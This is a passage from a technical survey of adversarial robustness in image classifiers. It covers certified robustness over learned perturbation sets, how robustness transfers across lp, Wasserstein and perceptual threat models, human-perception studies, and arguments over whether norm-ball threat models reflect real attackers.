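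| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

An image without a certificate may have a real counterexample, or the verifier may have run out of time. The rows also come from different generators, so their radii aren't comparable.

All three radii are small compared with the spread of the codes. They are measured in standard deviations of the prior. If the code is a single number, a ball of radius 0.1 contains at most 8% of the codes drawn from the prior, and the share is smaller for longer codes. Wong and Kolter's rule for choosing the radius would normally give a much larger ball.

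Classifiers trained with invariant risk minimisation and with adversarial training on pixel changes had almost the same average accuracy on sheared digits from the generator. At radius 0.1, though, verification certified 37.0% of the tested images for invariant risk minimisation and 73.8% for adversarial training. Training on random samples from a learned model of shear again did best, with 86.6%.

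### From generated images to real ones

A complete proof covers every image that the generator can make from x with a code in the ball. It covers a real sheared digit only if the generator can reproduce that digit exactly. Extending the proof to a real image that the generator only approximates would also require certifying an l_2 ball around each generated image, large enough to include the real one. For Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 corruptions, that ball's radius would typically be almost eight times the standard one.

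There is also no bound on the generator's worst output, so people still have to inspect the counterexamples. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues compare this to industrial practice, where verification teams keep revising a specification with the people who build the product. They also note that collecting examples of a new change, such as photographs of the same street at different times of day, can be expensive, but argue that safety may justify the expense.

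The other obstacle is scale, because their verifier handles only networks much smaller than a standard ResNet. Latent smoothing worked with a 28-layer residual network, but its guarantee is weaker. So far, the stronger guarantee has been available only for small classifiers.

### The competition benchmark

*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) lists the sheared digits as a benchmark named dist_shift. Teams submit tools that must either prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The time limits for one benchmark can total at most six hours, which favours small problems like this one.

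Five of the seven teams in 2023 entered dist_shift. One of their tools was Marabou, the verifier Wu, Tagomori and colleagues had built their method on. Marabou came second in the competition overall. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had previously split problems into cases only at ReLU units. That year its developers extended this to general nonlinear functions, so it could also keep improving its bounds on curved units after a first attempt failed.

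On another of the competition's benchmarks, which used vision transformers, the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou's entry was unsound because the optimisation software it called could report that no counterexample existed when there should have been one. Brix and colleagues include a note from the Marabou team, which was still working on the problem when the report appeared.

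## Does robustness to one perturbation set carry over to another?

Training against a convenient perturbation set would be enough if it also protected a model from changes outside that set. The Wasserstein ball needs this transfer because its usual radii exclude most of the shifts and rotations that motivated its use.

Hu and colleagues tested this by applying fixed translations, rotations and Gaussian blurs to the test images and comparing an ordinary network with one they had trained against their own Wasserstein attack. The table gives each network's accuracy.

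| Change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, Wasserstein-trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, Wasserstein-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 92.8% | 94.8% | 84.4% |
| Translation by 5% of the width | 97.8% | 91.2% | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Translation by 10% | 85.8% | 82.3% | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Translation by 20% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 93.6% | 81.7% |
| Rotation by 5° | 98.5% | 91.0% | 91.6% | 82.8% |
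| Rotation by 10° | 97.7% | 88.7% | 86.6% | 81.3% |
| Rotation by 20° | 91.9% | 79.1% | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| Blur, 3 pixels wide | 98.6% | 88.0% | 35.1% | 69.5% |
| Blur, 5 pixels wide | 93.1% | 75.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Blur, 7 pixels wide | 62.4% | 58.4% | 15.4% | 24.7% |

On MNIST, the Wasserstein-trained network does worse on eight of the nine changes and better on the other by one point. On CIFAR-10, it does better on all three blurs and the largest rotation, and worse on everything else.

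Some of the losses reflect its lower accuracy on unaltered images. A drop of 10 points on clean CIFAR-10 images is not unusual for adversarial training. Bunzel found average gaps of 3.5 to 17.5 points between adversarially trained models and ordinary ones with matching architectures. The gains on CIFAR-10 all come where the ordinary network's accuracy is low, at 64.1% or less. Translations hardly affect that network, so protecting it against them could add little.

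The improvement on blur may not be specific to Wasserstein training, because training on norm balls also helps with common corruptions. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, measured 66.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C for an ordinary network, 75.0% after l_infinity training and 82.7% after l_2 training. Hu and colleagues didn't include a network trained on norm balls in their comparison, so we can't tell how much the choice of perturbation set mattered.

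They offer two explanations for the poor transfer. One is that current defences work only at small radii, and better ones should eventually cover natural changes too. The MNIST network's results are consistent with this. Their attack reduces its accuracy to 14% at a radius of about 1, which is roughly the distance of a 5% translation.

The other explanation is that the ball allows too many kinds of change, including scattered ones unlike any natural shift or blur. The same network classifies 91.2% of the translated digits correctly, so the worst change at that distance causes far more errors than translation does. Much of the training may therefore go into resisting changes that no camera would produce.

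This second explanation seems more important, since a larger radius also admits more scattered changes. Hu and colleagues suggest limiting the variance of the movements. They also suggest smoothing the gradient before each attack step, which would favour smooth changes. They point out that the 5 by 5 window rules out translations of more than two pixels, whatever the radius. They consider ordinary data augmentation effective for narrow sets such as rotations.

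### Why protection against one change can expose a model to another

Robustness is certain to carry over when one set lies inside another. Otherwise it depends on which features of the image the model uses. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, show this with a simple two-class problem. The label y is +1 or −1, and each example has two sources of evidence about it:

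- one strong feature, x_0, which equals y with some fixed probability and −y otherwise
- d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η shrinks in proportion to 1/√d

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Their sum has mean 300 or −300 and standard deviation 100, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An l_infinity attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 reverses the mean of the sum but barely changes x_0. An l_1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can change x_0 from +1 to −1, but using the whole budget on the weak features would only lower the mean of their sum from 300 to 298.

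A classifier that relies on x_0 therefore resists the l_infinity attack and fails under the l_1 attack, while one that relies on the sum does the opposite. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can avoid this trade-off by combining the features. For this distribution, every classifier's average error under the two attacks is at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

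They prove a similar result for l_infinity noise and small rotations or translations. Here the features form a grid, and the spatial attacker can move x_0 to any of N positions. Ignoring those positions protects the classifier from the move but also discards the evidence that best withstands l_infinity noise. The average error is at least one half minus a term proportional to 1/√N.

Tramèr and Boneh don't claim their theorems prove that the conflict is unavoidable for real images, which are more complicated. But their MNIST experiments show a strong conflict. A network trained on l_infinity attacks had 91.1% accuracy under those attacks and about 12% under l_1 or l_2 attacks. A network trained on l_2 attacks had 71.8% accuracy under l_2, 68.0% under l_1 and 0.4% under l_infinity.

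They then trained on all three norms, either using the most damaging of the three attacked images or averaging the loss over all of them. Against an attacker who could choose any of the three norms, the first method reached 52.4% accuracy and the second 49.9%. If robustness to one norm did not conflict with robustness to the others, a single network could have reached 71.8%.

Part of the shortfall came from gradient masking, where a network gives gradient attacks no useful direction to follow. The l_infinity-trained network learned filters that ignore any pixel below a threshold. An l_infinity attacker can't lift a black pixel above the threshold, so the filters do defend against that attack. An l_1 or l_2 attacker can, but the gradient is zero until the pixel crosses the threshold, so PGD doesn't find the change. Maini and colleagues' own l_infinity-trained network kept 68.8% accuracy under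 l_2 PGD but 18.2% under the boundary attack, which doesn't use gradients.

The conflict was milder on CIFAR-10. Training on the worse of an l_infinity and an l_1 attack gave 61.1% accuracy against both, compared with a best possible 66.2%. For l_infinity noise and spatial changes, accuracy was 65.7%, compared with a best possible 71.0%.

A model that is robust to each of two perturbation sets can still be vulnerable to mixtures of them. When Tramèr and Boneh split the attacker's budget between l_infinity noise and a rotation or translation, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing l_infinity and l_1 noise on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by only three points. This fits their proof that, for a linear classifier, mixing norm-bounded perturbations makes an attack no stronger than using them separately.

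### Training against several norms at once

Maini and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original Wasserstein attack, argued that much of the problem lay in the training attack. Running three separate attacks and keeping the worst result means that each search ignores the changes the other two norms allow. Their method, multi steepest descent, makes the choice at every step:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered image.
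2. Make three candidates, one for each norm. The l_infinity candidate changes every pixel value by the same amount, the l_2 candidate follows the gradient itself, and the l_1 candidate changes only a few values with large gradients.
3. Project each candidate onto the ball for its own norm.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest loss, and repeat.

The search can therefore begin with an l_2 step and continue with an l_1 step if that does more damage. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results. An image counts towards the last column only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack.

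| Training method | Clean | l_infinity, 0.03 | l_2, 0.5 | l_1, 12 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity attacks only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| l_2 attacks only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Worst of three separate attacks | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average over three attacks | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

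Multi steepest descent loses less than three points of l_infinity accuracy and is more accurate under l_2 attacks than training on l_2 alone. On MNIST it reached 58.4% against all three norms, compared with 42.1% for the worst-of-three method. These figures come from a larger set of attacks with up to ten restarts. Under an evaluation like that of Tramèr and Boneh, the same MNIST network scored 65.2%, compared with their 52.4%.

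The method is also easier to tune. About 40% of its MNIST training runs exceeded 50% accuracy in a quicker test, while only 10% of the worst-of-three runs exceeded 40%.

In one MNIST experiment, Maini and colleagues left the l_2 attack out of training and lost only two points of accuracy under l_2 PGD. Croce and Hein (2021) give a geometric reason for this kind of transfer in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models*. If a linear classifier gives the same label throughout an l_1 ball and an l_infinity ball, it also gives that label to every weighted average of points from the two. These averages make up the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains both balls.

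For CIFAR-10 with an l_1 ball of radius 12 and an l_infinity ball of radius 8/255, the largest l_2 ball inside their union has a radius of about 0.22. By Croce and Hein's formula, the largest l_2 ball inside the convex hull of the two balls has a radius of 0.61, which exceeds the standard radius of 0.5. Neural networks aren't linear, but ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so Croce and Hein expect the result to hold approximately for them.

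They used this to train on l_1 and l_infinity attacks alone. Starting from an l_infinity-trained network, three passes through the CIFAR-10 training data raised accuracy against all three norms from 7.7% to 42.2%. Multi steepest descent reached 42.6% from the same starting point, but each pass took almost twice as long. With a much larger network, their method exceeded 51%.

The l_1 results also matter for the Wasserstein ball, which lies inside an l_1 ball of twice its radius once images are normalised. A CIFAR-10 image of average brightness has a total pixel value of roughly 1,450, so an l_1 ball of radius 12 around it contains the Wasserstein ball of radius 0.004. A network trained with multi steepest descent should therefore have about 53% accuracy at that Wasserstein radius, assuming the l_1 attacks found most of its failures. Wu and colleagues measured 56.8% at radius 0.005 for a network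 trained specifically on Wasserstein attacks, so the specialised training may add little at such small radii.

Networks trained on different norms also fail in different ways. Shirian and colleagues looked for the lowest limit on the change to any single pixel that preserved 95% of an l_1 attack's success. For Croce and Hein's l_1-trained network, the limit was 32/255. For two l_infinity-trained networks, one of their attacks reached 95% only with no limit, as one would expect if l_infinity training protects against small, widespread changes but not large, concentrated ones. However, a different l_1 attack still succeeded on those networks with limits of 64/255 and 4/255, so the evidence is mixed.

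*S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights to an existing method for training against unions of norm balls. It reports the best accuracy so far against all three norms on CIFAR-10 at two choices of radii.

### Attacks that training never included

Training on a union still requires someone to list the attacks in advance. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) presents a test made up of six attacks that developers are supposed to leave out of training. The attacks are l_1 noise, elastic warping, changes to the image's JPEG encoding, and added fog, snow and Gabor noise (a striped texture). For each attack, an optimiser chooses the details that most mislead the classifier.

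The score for each attack is the model's total accuracy over six attack strengths, divided by the best accuracy achieved by training on that attack and multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means the model does as well as one trained on that attack. The table gives results on 100 ImageNet classes, with l_infinity radii in units of 1/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | l_infinity score | Average score on the six unseen attacks |
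|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| l_infinity, radius 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| l_infinity, radius 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| l_infinity, radius 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| l_infinity, radius 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Best l_2 training | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Best joint l_infinity and l_2 training | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Increasing the l_infinity training radius beyond about 8 made models less robust to the unseen attacks, even as their l_infinity scores rose. Someone who tested only l_infinity robustness would therefore have chosen a model less robust to the other attacks. Training on l_2 attacks transferred better, with large gains on every unseen attack except fog. Adding l_infinity attacks to the l_2 training doubled the computation and raised the average score by only 0.2.

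A model can improve a little without adversarial training. Training with AugMix raised a standard ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2 with almost no change in clean accuracy.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a later and broader test, evaluated 16 defended models on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The models did reasonably well on average, but every one did worse than random guessing against the worst of the 180 attacks. This worst-case standard is severe, since one weakness at the highest strength is enough to give a model a very low score.

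The choice of pretrained network also affects how well robustness transfers. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 1,440 ways of fine-tuning pretrained networks on l_infinity attacks, and also tests the resulting networks on l_1 and l_2 attacks and common corruptions. Convolutional networks with supervised pretraining on large data sets often did best, ahead of the more popular attention-based designs.

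### Training on a perceptual distance

Another approach is to choose one set broad enough to contain most of the others. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, aim for the set of all changes that people can't see. They approximate it with LPIPS, a distance that compares how a neural network responds to two images. If φ(x) lists the network's internal activations for image x, after rescaling, the distance between x and x′ is

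d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

In a comparison with human vision, people saw an original and an attacked image for one second each and judged whether the two were the same. Across seven attacks at three strengths, LPIPS distances computed with AlexNet, an older network, had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference.

Perceptual adversarial training searches for the worst image within a fixed LPIPS distance. Because the set of images within that distance has no simple shape, the search uses a penalty for exceeding the distance instead of exact projection. The next table compares this method with training on single attacks, again on 100 ImageNet classes. The attack strengths were set using the human study so that all five attacks were about equally noticeable.

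| Training attack | l_infinity | l_2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| l_2 | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| JPEG | 13.7% | 1.8% | 74.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% | 0.1% |
| Spatial | 2.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 65.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Recolouring | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| Perceptual | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

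Transfer often works in only one direction. Training on l_infinity attacks gives some protection against recolouring, probably because recolouring also changes each pixel by a limited amount. But recolouring has to change similar colours in similar ways, so training on it doesn't prepare a network for independent changes to every pixel. Training on spatial attacks protects against almost no other kind of attack. The most useful single attack to train on is again l_2.

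Perceptual training more than doubles the best accuracy of other methods against all five attacks, although it trains on none of them. On CIFAR-10, it reached 27.8% accuracy against four attacks, while training on the worst of those four reached 21.4% and took four times as long. Perceptual training had lower accuracy on clean images, at 71.6% compared with 84.0%.

Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the transfer to the breadth of the perturbation set. LPIPS assigns similar distances to different attacks that people notice equally often, while l_p distances vary widely between them. An LPIPS ball of moderate radius can therefore cover them all, whereas an l_2 ball would have to be very large to do so.

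However, the trained networks aren't robust over the LPIPS set itself. The strongest perceptual attack reduced the best ImageNet network to 2.4% accuracy and the best CIFAR-10 network to 9.8%. Containment therefore can't fully explain the gains on the five narrower attacks. The variety of the training images probably helped too, as it did for networks trained on random samples from a learned set.

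Purification uses a generative model to clean each image before classification, so it does not require choosing a training attack. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that such methods handle unseen kinds of attack better than adversarial training does. But they can depend heavily on the generative model's training data. When a purifier used a model trained on CIFAR-10 to clean CIFAR-100 images, accuracy fell sharply both with and without an attack.

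## Do convenient threat models capture the failures that matter?

The case for testing models on a perturbation set that is easy to define and search rests on three premises:

- The set contains the changes that preserve an image's meaning, and no others.
- Real attackers keep to changes in the set.
- When a model becomes more robust over the set, the systems that use it become more secure or more reliable.

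Researchers have mostly debated these premises for norm balls, but much of the debate also bears on Wasserstein balls and learned sets.

### What people see and what norms measure

A norm ball leaves out many harmless changes. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured two CIFAR-10 pictures that another group had slightly rotated and shifted. A person still sees a dog and a horse, but a network classified them as a cat and a truck. In each picture, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values had changed, and the l_2 distance from the original was at least 15.8, more than thirty times the standard radius.

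Sharif and colleagues then tested whether a norm ball also includes harmful changes. They asked 399 people, recruited online, to label 25 small images each. Some participants saw unaltered images, and others saw adversarial examples meant to fool only a network. The rest saw images about equally far from the originals, but altered to mislead people as well. The networks were the adversarially trained ones from Mądry and colleagues. The table shows how often people chose the original label.

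| Norm and data set | Size of the change | Unaltered | Meant to fool the network | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_0, MNIST | 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l_2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l_infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team made the digits in the last column by hand, changing about 35 pixels in each of 75 images. People were nearly as confident about these digits as about the unaltered ones, so they probably saw a different digit rather than guessing. On CIFAR-10 their confidence dropped, which suggests the attack made the pictures hard to recognise.

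The l_0 result is the most convincing, because the hand-made changes were no larger than those of an ordinary attack. The other two radii are large by current standards. The l_2 radius of 6 is twelve times the one RobustBench uses, and the l_infinity radius of 0.1 is about three times RobustBench's. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller changes might not mislead people, although attacks on networks might then fail more often too. The 2024 human study of attacked CIFAR-10 images found that the problem is smaller at smaller radii but still present.

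People can label an image correctly and still notice that someone has altered it. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) studied when a change first becomes noticeable. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a change to a photograph and stopped when they could just see a difference. The analysis included only the 42 of 68 participants who passed the attention checks.

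No p-norm can fully capture how visible a change to an image is, because p-norms ignore where the changed pixels are. In one comparison, two changes to a photograph of a cat each altered 288 red values by the same amount. One scattered the altered values at random, while the other placed them around the cat's eyes. Any p-norm gives the two changes the same size, but people typically noticed the change around the eyes when the values shifted by 37 levels, and the scattered one only at 62. Of the measures tested, the 3-norm fitted human judgement best, but almost nobody uses it. Sen and colleagues also surveyed 27 widely cited attack papers that used p-norms and found that half had adopted them because other papers did.

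The same experiment counts against the earth mover's distance, because people tolerated far more of it when the whole picture changed than when a small rectangle did. However, Sen and colleagues compute the distance between one-dimensional histograms, so the result may not hold for distances computed across a grid of pixels. Their experiment also used only three photographs.

Other ready-made measures have similar faults. Structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure of image quality, compares brightness, contrast and local patterns. Sharif and colleagues found that two portraits with different faces scored 0.95 out of 1, while the slightly rotated and shifted horse scored only 0.36 against its original. Combining measures doesn't automatically help. If a change must meet every condition, the combined set excludes any harmless change that fails one of them. If a change has to meet only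 one condition, the set admits every harmful change that any of them admits.

Distances learned from human judgements come closer to matching perception. The LPIPS distance that Laidlaw and colleagues used tracked what people noticed across seven attacks. But an attacker can also target the distance. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that barely visible changes can reverse which of two distorted images a metric rates as closer to a reference. A metric that agrees with people on ordinary distortions may therefore disagree with them on the ones an attacker would choose.

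### Models that ignore changes to the label

If a perturbation set contains images with a different true label, adversarial training on it trains a model to get those images wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting failures invariance adversarial examples. People see a new digit or object in these images, but the model's prediction stays the same.

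To make such examples from an MNIST digit, they searched for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it as far as the norm ball permitted. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

A deliberate change of l_infinity size 0.3 can turn one digit into another, although random noise of the same size leaves the digit readable. At radius 0.3, the automated method succeeded on 21% of digits and hand editing on 26%. At radius 0.4, the automated method succeeded on 37% and hand editing on 88%.

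Robust models did worse than an undefended one on these images. At radius 0.3, the undefended network agreed with people on a third of the successfully altered digits, and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues agreed on none. The comparison covers only about twenty digits, but models trained at larger radii also agreed with people less often, and even a network trained at radius 0.2 was more vulnerable than an undefended one to changes of 0.3 or more.

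The most striking case is a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-made digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The robustness proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees the wrong answer whenever the true label changes inside the ball.

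Such a model can still score well on MNIST because the digits are centred and straightened, which leaves few images halfway between a 3 and a 5. Crude features can also predict the label. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, even under noise of size 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but models trained at large radii still did worse than the undefended model.

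Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance aligned with human labels is as hard as solving the classification problem. A distance is aligned if, for any image x, every image with the same label is closer to x than any image with a different label. With such a distance, one could classify perfectly by storing one example of each class and picking the nearest. The result applies to Wasserstein and perceptual distances as well as to norms.

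Their definition is strict, though, because it requires every picture of a dog to be closer to a given dog picture than any picture of a cat is. A useful perturbation set only needs to avoid label changes near each image. A small enough ball usually does this, but it also leaves out many harmless changes.

The direct evidence so far comes from MNIST, the only image data set on which models withstand large changes. Tramèr and colleagues show that the conflict also exists in principle for photographs. An l_2 change of 19 can replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is invisible. Nobody has trained an ImageNet model that withstands arbitrary changes of that size, so this failure can't yet appear in tests.

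### Attackers have easier options

Even if a norm ball matched human perception exactly, it would describe a real threat only if attackers had some reason to stay inside it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for such cases. They sorted attacks by what the attacker may submit and tried to find a real system for each kind.

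| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with an indistinguishable change | None found |
| A given image with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks unsuspicious | A disguise that fools both a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises faces |

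An attacker may well prefer a subtle change, such as to escape blame for longer, but Gilmer and colleagues found no case in which a visible change would have been useless. People watching a pirated boxing match, for example, don't mind an odd border around the picture. Spammers and malware writers also create their own examples instead of starting from a random one in somebody's test set.

The usual motivating examples are also unconvincing, because the attacker has easier options. Many papers describe an attacker who makes a self-driving car misread a stop sign by changing the sign imperceptibly. Knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it is far easier and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Similarly, a driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets can buy a spray that makes a number plate unreadable in photographs. Making the classifier more robust to pixel-level changes would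 not prevent either attack.

Attackers can also submit ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack and point out that defences often make it easier, because they lower accuracy on unaltered images. People with no apparent expertise fooled a phone app that recognises hot dogs in much the same way, using a granola bar and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

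One can calculate when the loss of ordinary accuracy is worth it. If a defence costs L points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains G points under attack, and a share p of inputs comes from attackers, the defence pays off when

p · G > (1 − p) · L, or p > L / (L + G)

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of this kind for a defence called adversarial logit pairing. Under a ten-step l_infinity attack, the defended model was more accurate overall than an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers. This implies that the defence gained about 13 percentage points of accuracy under attack for each point it lost on ordinary inputs. The comparison weights all errors equally and assumes that attackers use that particular attack. If a stronger attack reduced the gain, the required share of attacker inputs would rise.

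Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with part of this argument. In a separate passage he argues that deployment conditions differ from a random test set, and that the number of errors matters less than how easily attackers can find them, repeat them and transfer them to other models. According to the paper, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm ball as a toy problem and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones.

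In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues tested how far the robustness of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network carried over to other attacks. They changed only background pixels more than two pixels from the digit's stroke. The digits remained perfectly clear, but the network misclassified every one. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, typically within six attempts.

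Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*. The team, mostly from Microsoft, had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users and tried to break them. They judged that most relevant attackers can't make tiny changes to a model's input, and that those who can have no reason to keep their changes small. Crude attacks were more likely than sophisticated ones and just as hard to stop.

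Many of the weaknesses the team found lay outside any single model. One model's output often becomes another's input, so if the first fails to reject an invalid input, the second has to process data it was never built for. Making each model more accurate didn't fix errors in the code that combined their outputs. The team's attacks also rarely worked the first time, even though it had complete knowledge of the system. Blocking further queries after several suspicious inputs may therefore improve security more than making the classifier slightly more robust. This evidence comes from one company in 2020, so it may not represent what attackers do elsewhere or now.

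Physical attacks are a partial reply, because they show that people can fool models with carefully designed inputs outside the laboratory. Researchers have made glasses frames that mislead face recognition, stickers that keep a classifier from reading road signs, and objects that deceive laser-based depth sensors. Kolter also worked on such attacks in 2019. One used a mostly transparent sticker on a camera lens to alter every picture the camera took, and another used background music to keep a voice assistant from detecting its wake word.

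These attackers are limited by what they can print, place or play, and by how it looks or sounds to bystanders, rather than by a pixel budget. A patch on a sign may completely change the pixels in a small area, while a sticker on a camera lens puts faint dots in the same places in every picture. Evtimov and colleagues observed that physical attacks on video worked in some frames and failed in others, and they suggest using this inconsistency as a warning sign.

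Sound raises the same difficulty. Researchers have hidden voice commands both in noises that people can't understand and in recordings almost identical to the original. Gilmer and colleagues ask which a listener would find more suspicious. The answer depends on the room, and a brief burst of noise might attract no attention.

Norm balls describe some attackers better than others. Someone who uploads an image to an online service controls every pixel, so they can make any change in the ball, as well as changes outside it.

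### From a better score to a safer system

One can accept all of this and still defend norm balls as a first test. Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-ball threat model is very limited, but argue that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too. Robustness within the ball would then be necessary for security, though not sufficient. A precisely defined perturbation set also gives robustness a definite value that researchers can try to measure, while nobody can test a vague claim to resist "realistic attacks".

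Precision is an advantage, as the history of the Wasserstein ball shows. Others could show within a year that the first defence was weak because everyone agreed on what the attacker was allowed to do. The claim about necessity is less secure. It holds when a realistic attacker can make every change in the ball, as with uploaded images. For a camera on a car, the exact pattern of pixel changes that causes a failure may have no physical counterpart.

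Carlini and colleagues also give two reasons besides security to study worst cases. Doing so can find rare failures that random testing would miss, and it can measure how differently machines and people recognise things. Neither reason depends on a real attacker, so the arguments about stop signs and spam don't apply to them.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) give the fullest defence of norm balls in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*. They admit that the practical impact of this research is unclear, since companies deploy vulnerable models anyway and few use certified defences. They offer several arguments for continuing it, some stronger than others.

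They begin by claiming that a lack of robustness is a security problem, and cite the glasses, the stickers and web pages that trick ad-blockers. These examples support research on adversarial inputs in general but offer little support for norm balls, because the attackers did not keep their changes within one.

A better argument is that sensitivity to meaningless changes shows that a model relies on the wrong evidence. Suppose a classifier labels a cat as a dog because the picture contains a tennis ball, and tennis balls appeared with dogs in its training data. The classifier may do well on most pictures, but it's using an irrelevant feature. Mangal and colleagues reason that a model must likewise depend on something irrelevant if a meaningless change to the pixels alters its prediction. This is true whether or not anyone attacks the model. However, robustness doesn't show that a model uses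 the right evidence, since it can withstand every change in a perturbation ball by relying on a crude feature such as the number of bright pixels.

They also argue that larger models and data sets won't solve the problem without dedicated work, because even the largest classifiers and generative models still had adversarial examples in 2023.

Mangal and colleagues infer from two findings that making a perception model more robust can make the whole system safer. Researchers who prove safety properties of camera-guided machines have found that more accurate perception gives stronger guarantees, and models trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on the inputs where they are also robust. The inference may be correct, but the evidence is indirect. A correlation between accuracy and robustness across inputs doesn't show that raising one will raise the other, and adversarial training often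 lowers ordinary accuracy.

The claim that norm balls are the foundation for other sets holds up well as a claim about methods. Researchers can bound an angle of rotation with a norm, for instance, and then search or certify over that range with existing tools. Wong and Kolter did the same with a latent code. The evidence is mixed for robustness itself, because training on one set protects unevenly against others.

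Mangal and colleagues also argue that nobody can formally specify similarity of meaning. A second neural network could be used to check whether two images mean the same thing, but an attacker could then fool both it and the classifier, and any certificate that relied on it would be unsound. The attacks on similarity metrics make this a realistic worry. This is a good reason to keep using a simple set for proofs, but that set may still describe similarity of meaning poorly.

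Finally, they present certification as the way to end the cycle in which each new attack breaks the last defence. The guarantee assumes that the true label stays the same throughout each ball, and that images with different labels lie at least two radii apart. The hand-edited digits violate the first assumption on MNIST at radius 0.4. That assumption is much more plausible at the small radii common for photographs.

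Certificates can also be used after deployment. A system can check each image it receives and answer only if it can prove that the prediction is constant within the radius. If the attacker stayed within that radius, any answer is the same as for the unaltered original. The check must be very fast, but verifying a network after ordinary adversarial training can take up to five minutes per image. Mangal and colleagues favour networks with a built-in limit on how quickly the output can change, because one can calculate this limit in advance. An attacker can still disrupt the system by sending images on which it refuses to answer.

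They deny that such guarantees must reduce accuracy. If the classes are far enough apart, some function is accurate, robust and easy to certify. They acknowledge that training may not find this function, and networks that come close to it may have to be considerably larger. They can point to fast progress, since the best certified accuracies from these methods have risen by more than half on data sets such as CIFAR-10. But their comparison of certified and ordinary accuracy uses an l_2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, less than a third of the RobustBench radius.

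All of this assumes that researchers measure progress correctly. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports that tests of new attacks often have methodological flaws, even for familiar perturbation sets, and warns that guarantees based on those tests may be invalid. It proposes AttackBench, a shared protocol that ranks attack implementations by how well they expose a model's worst case.

### What the Wasserstein and learned sets repair

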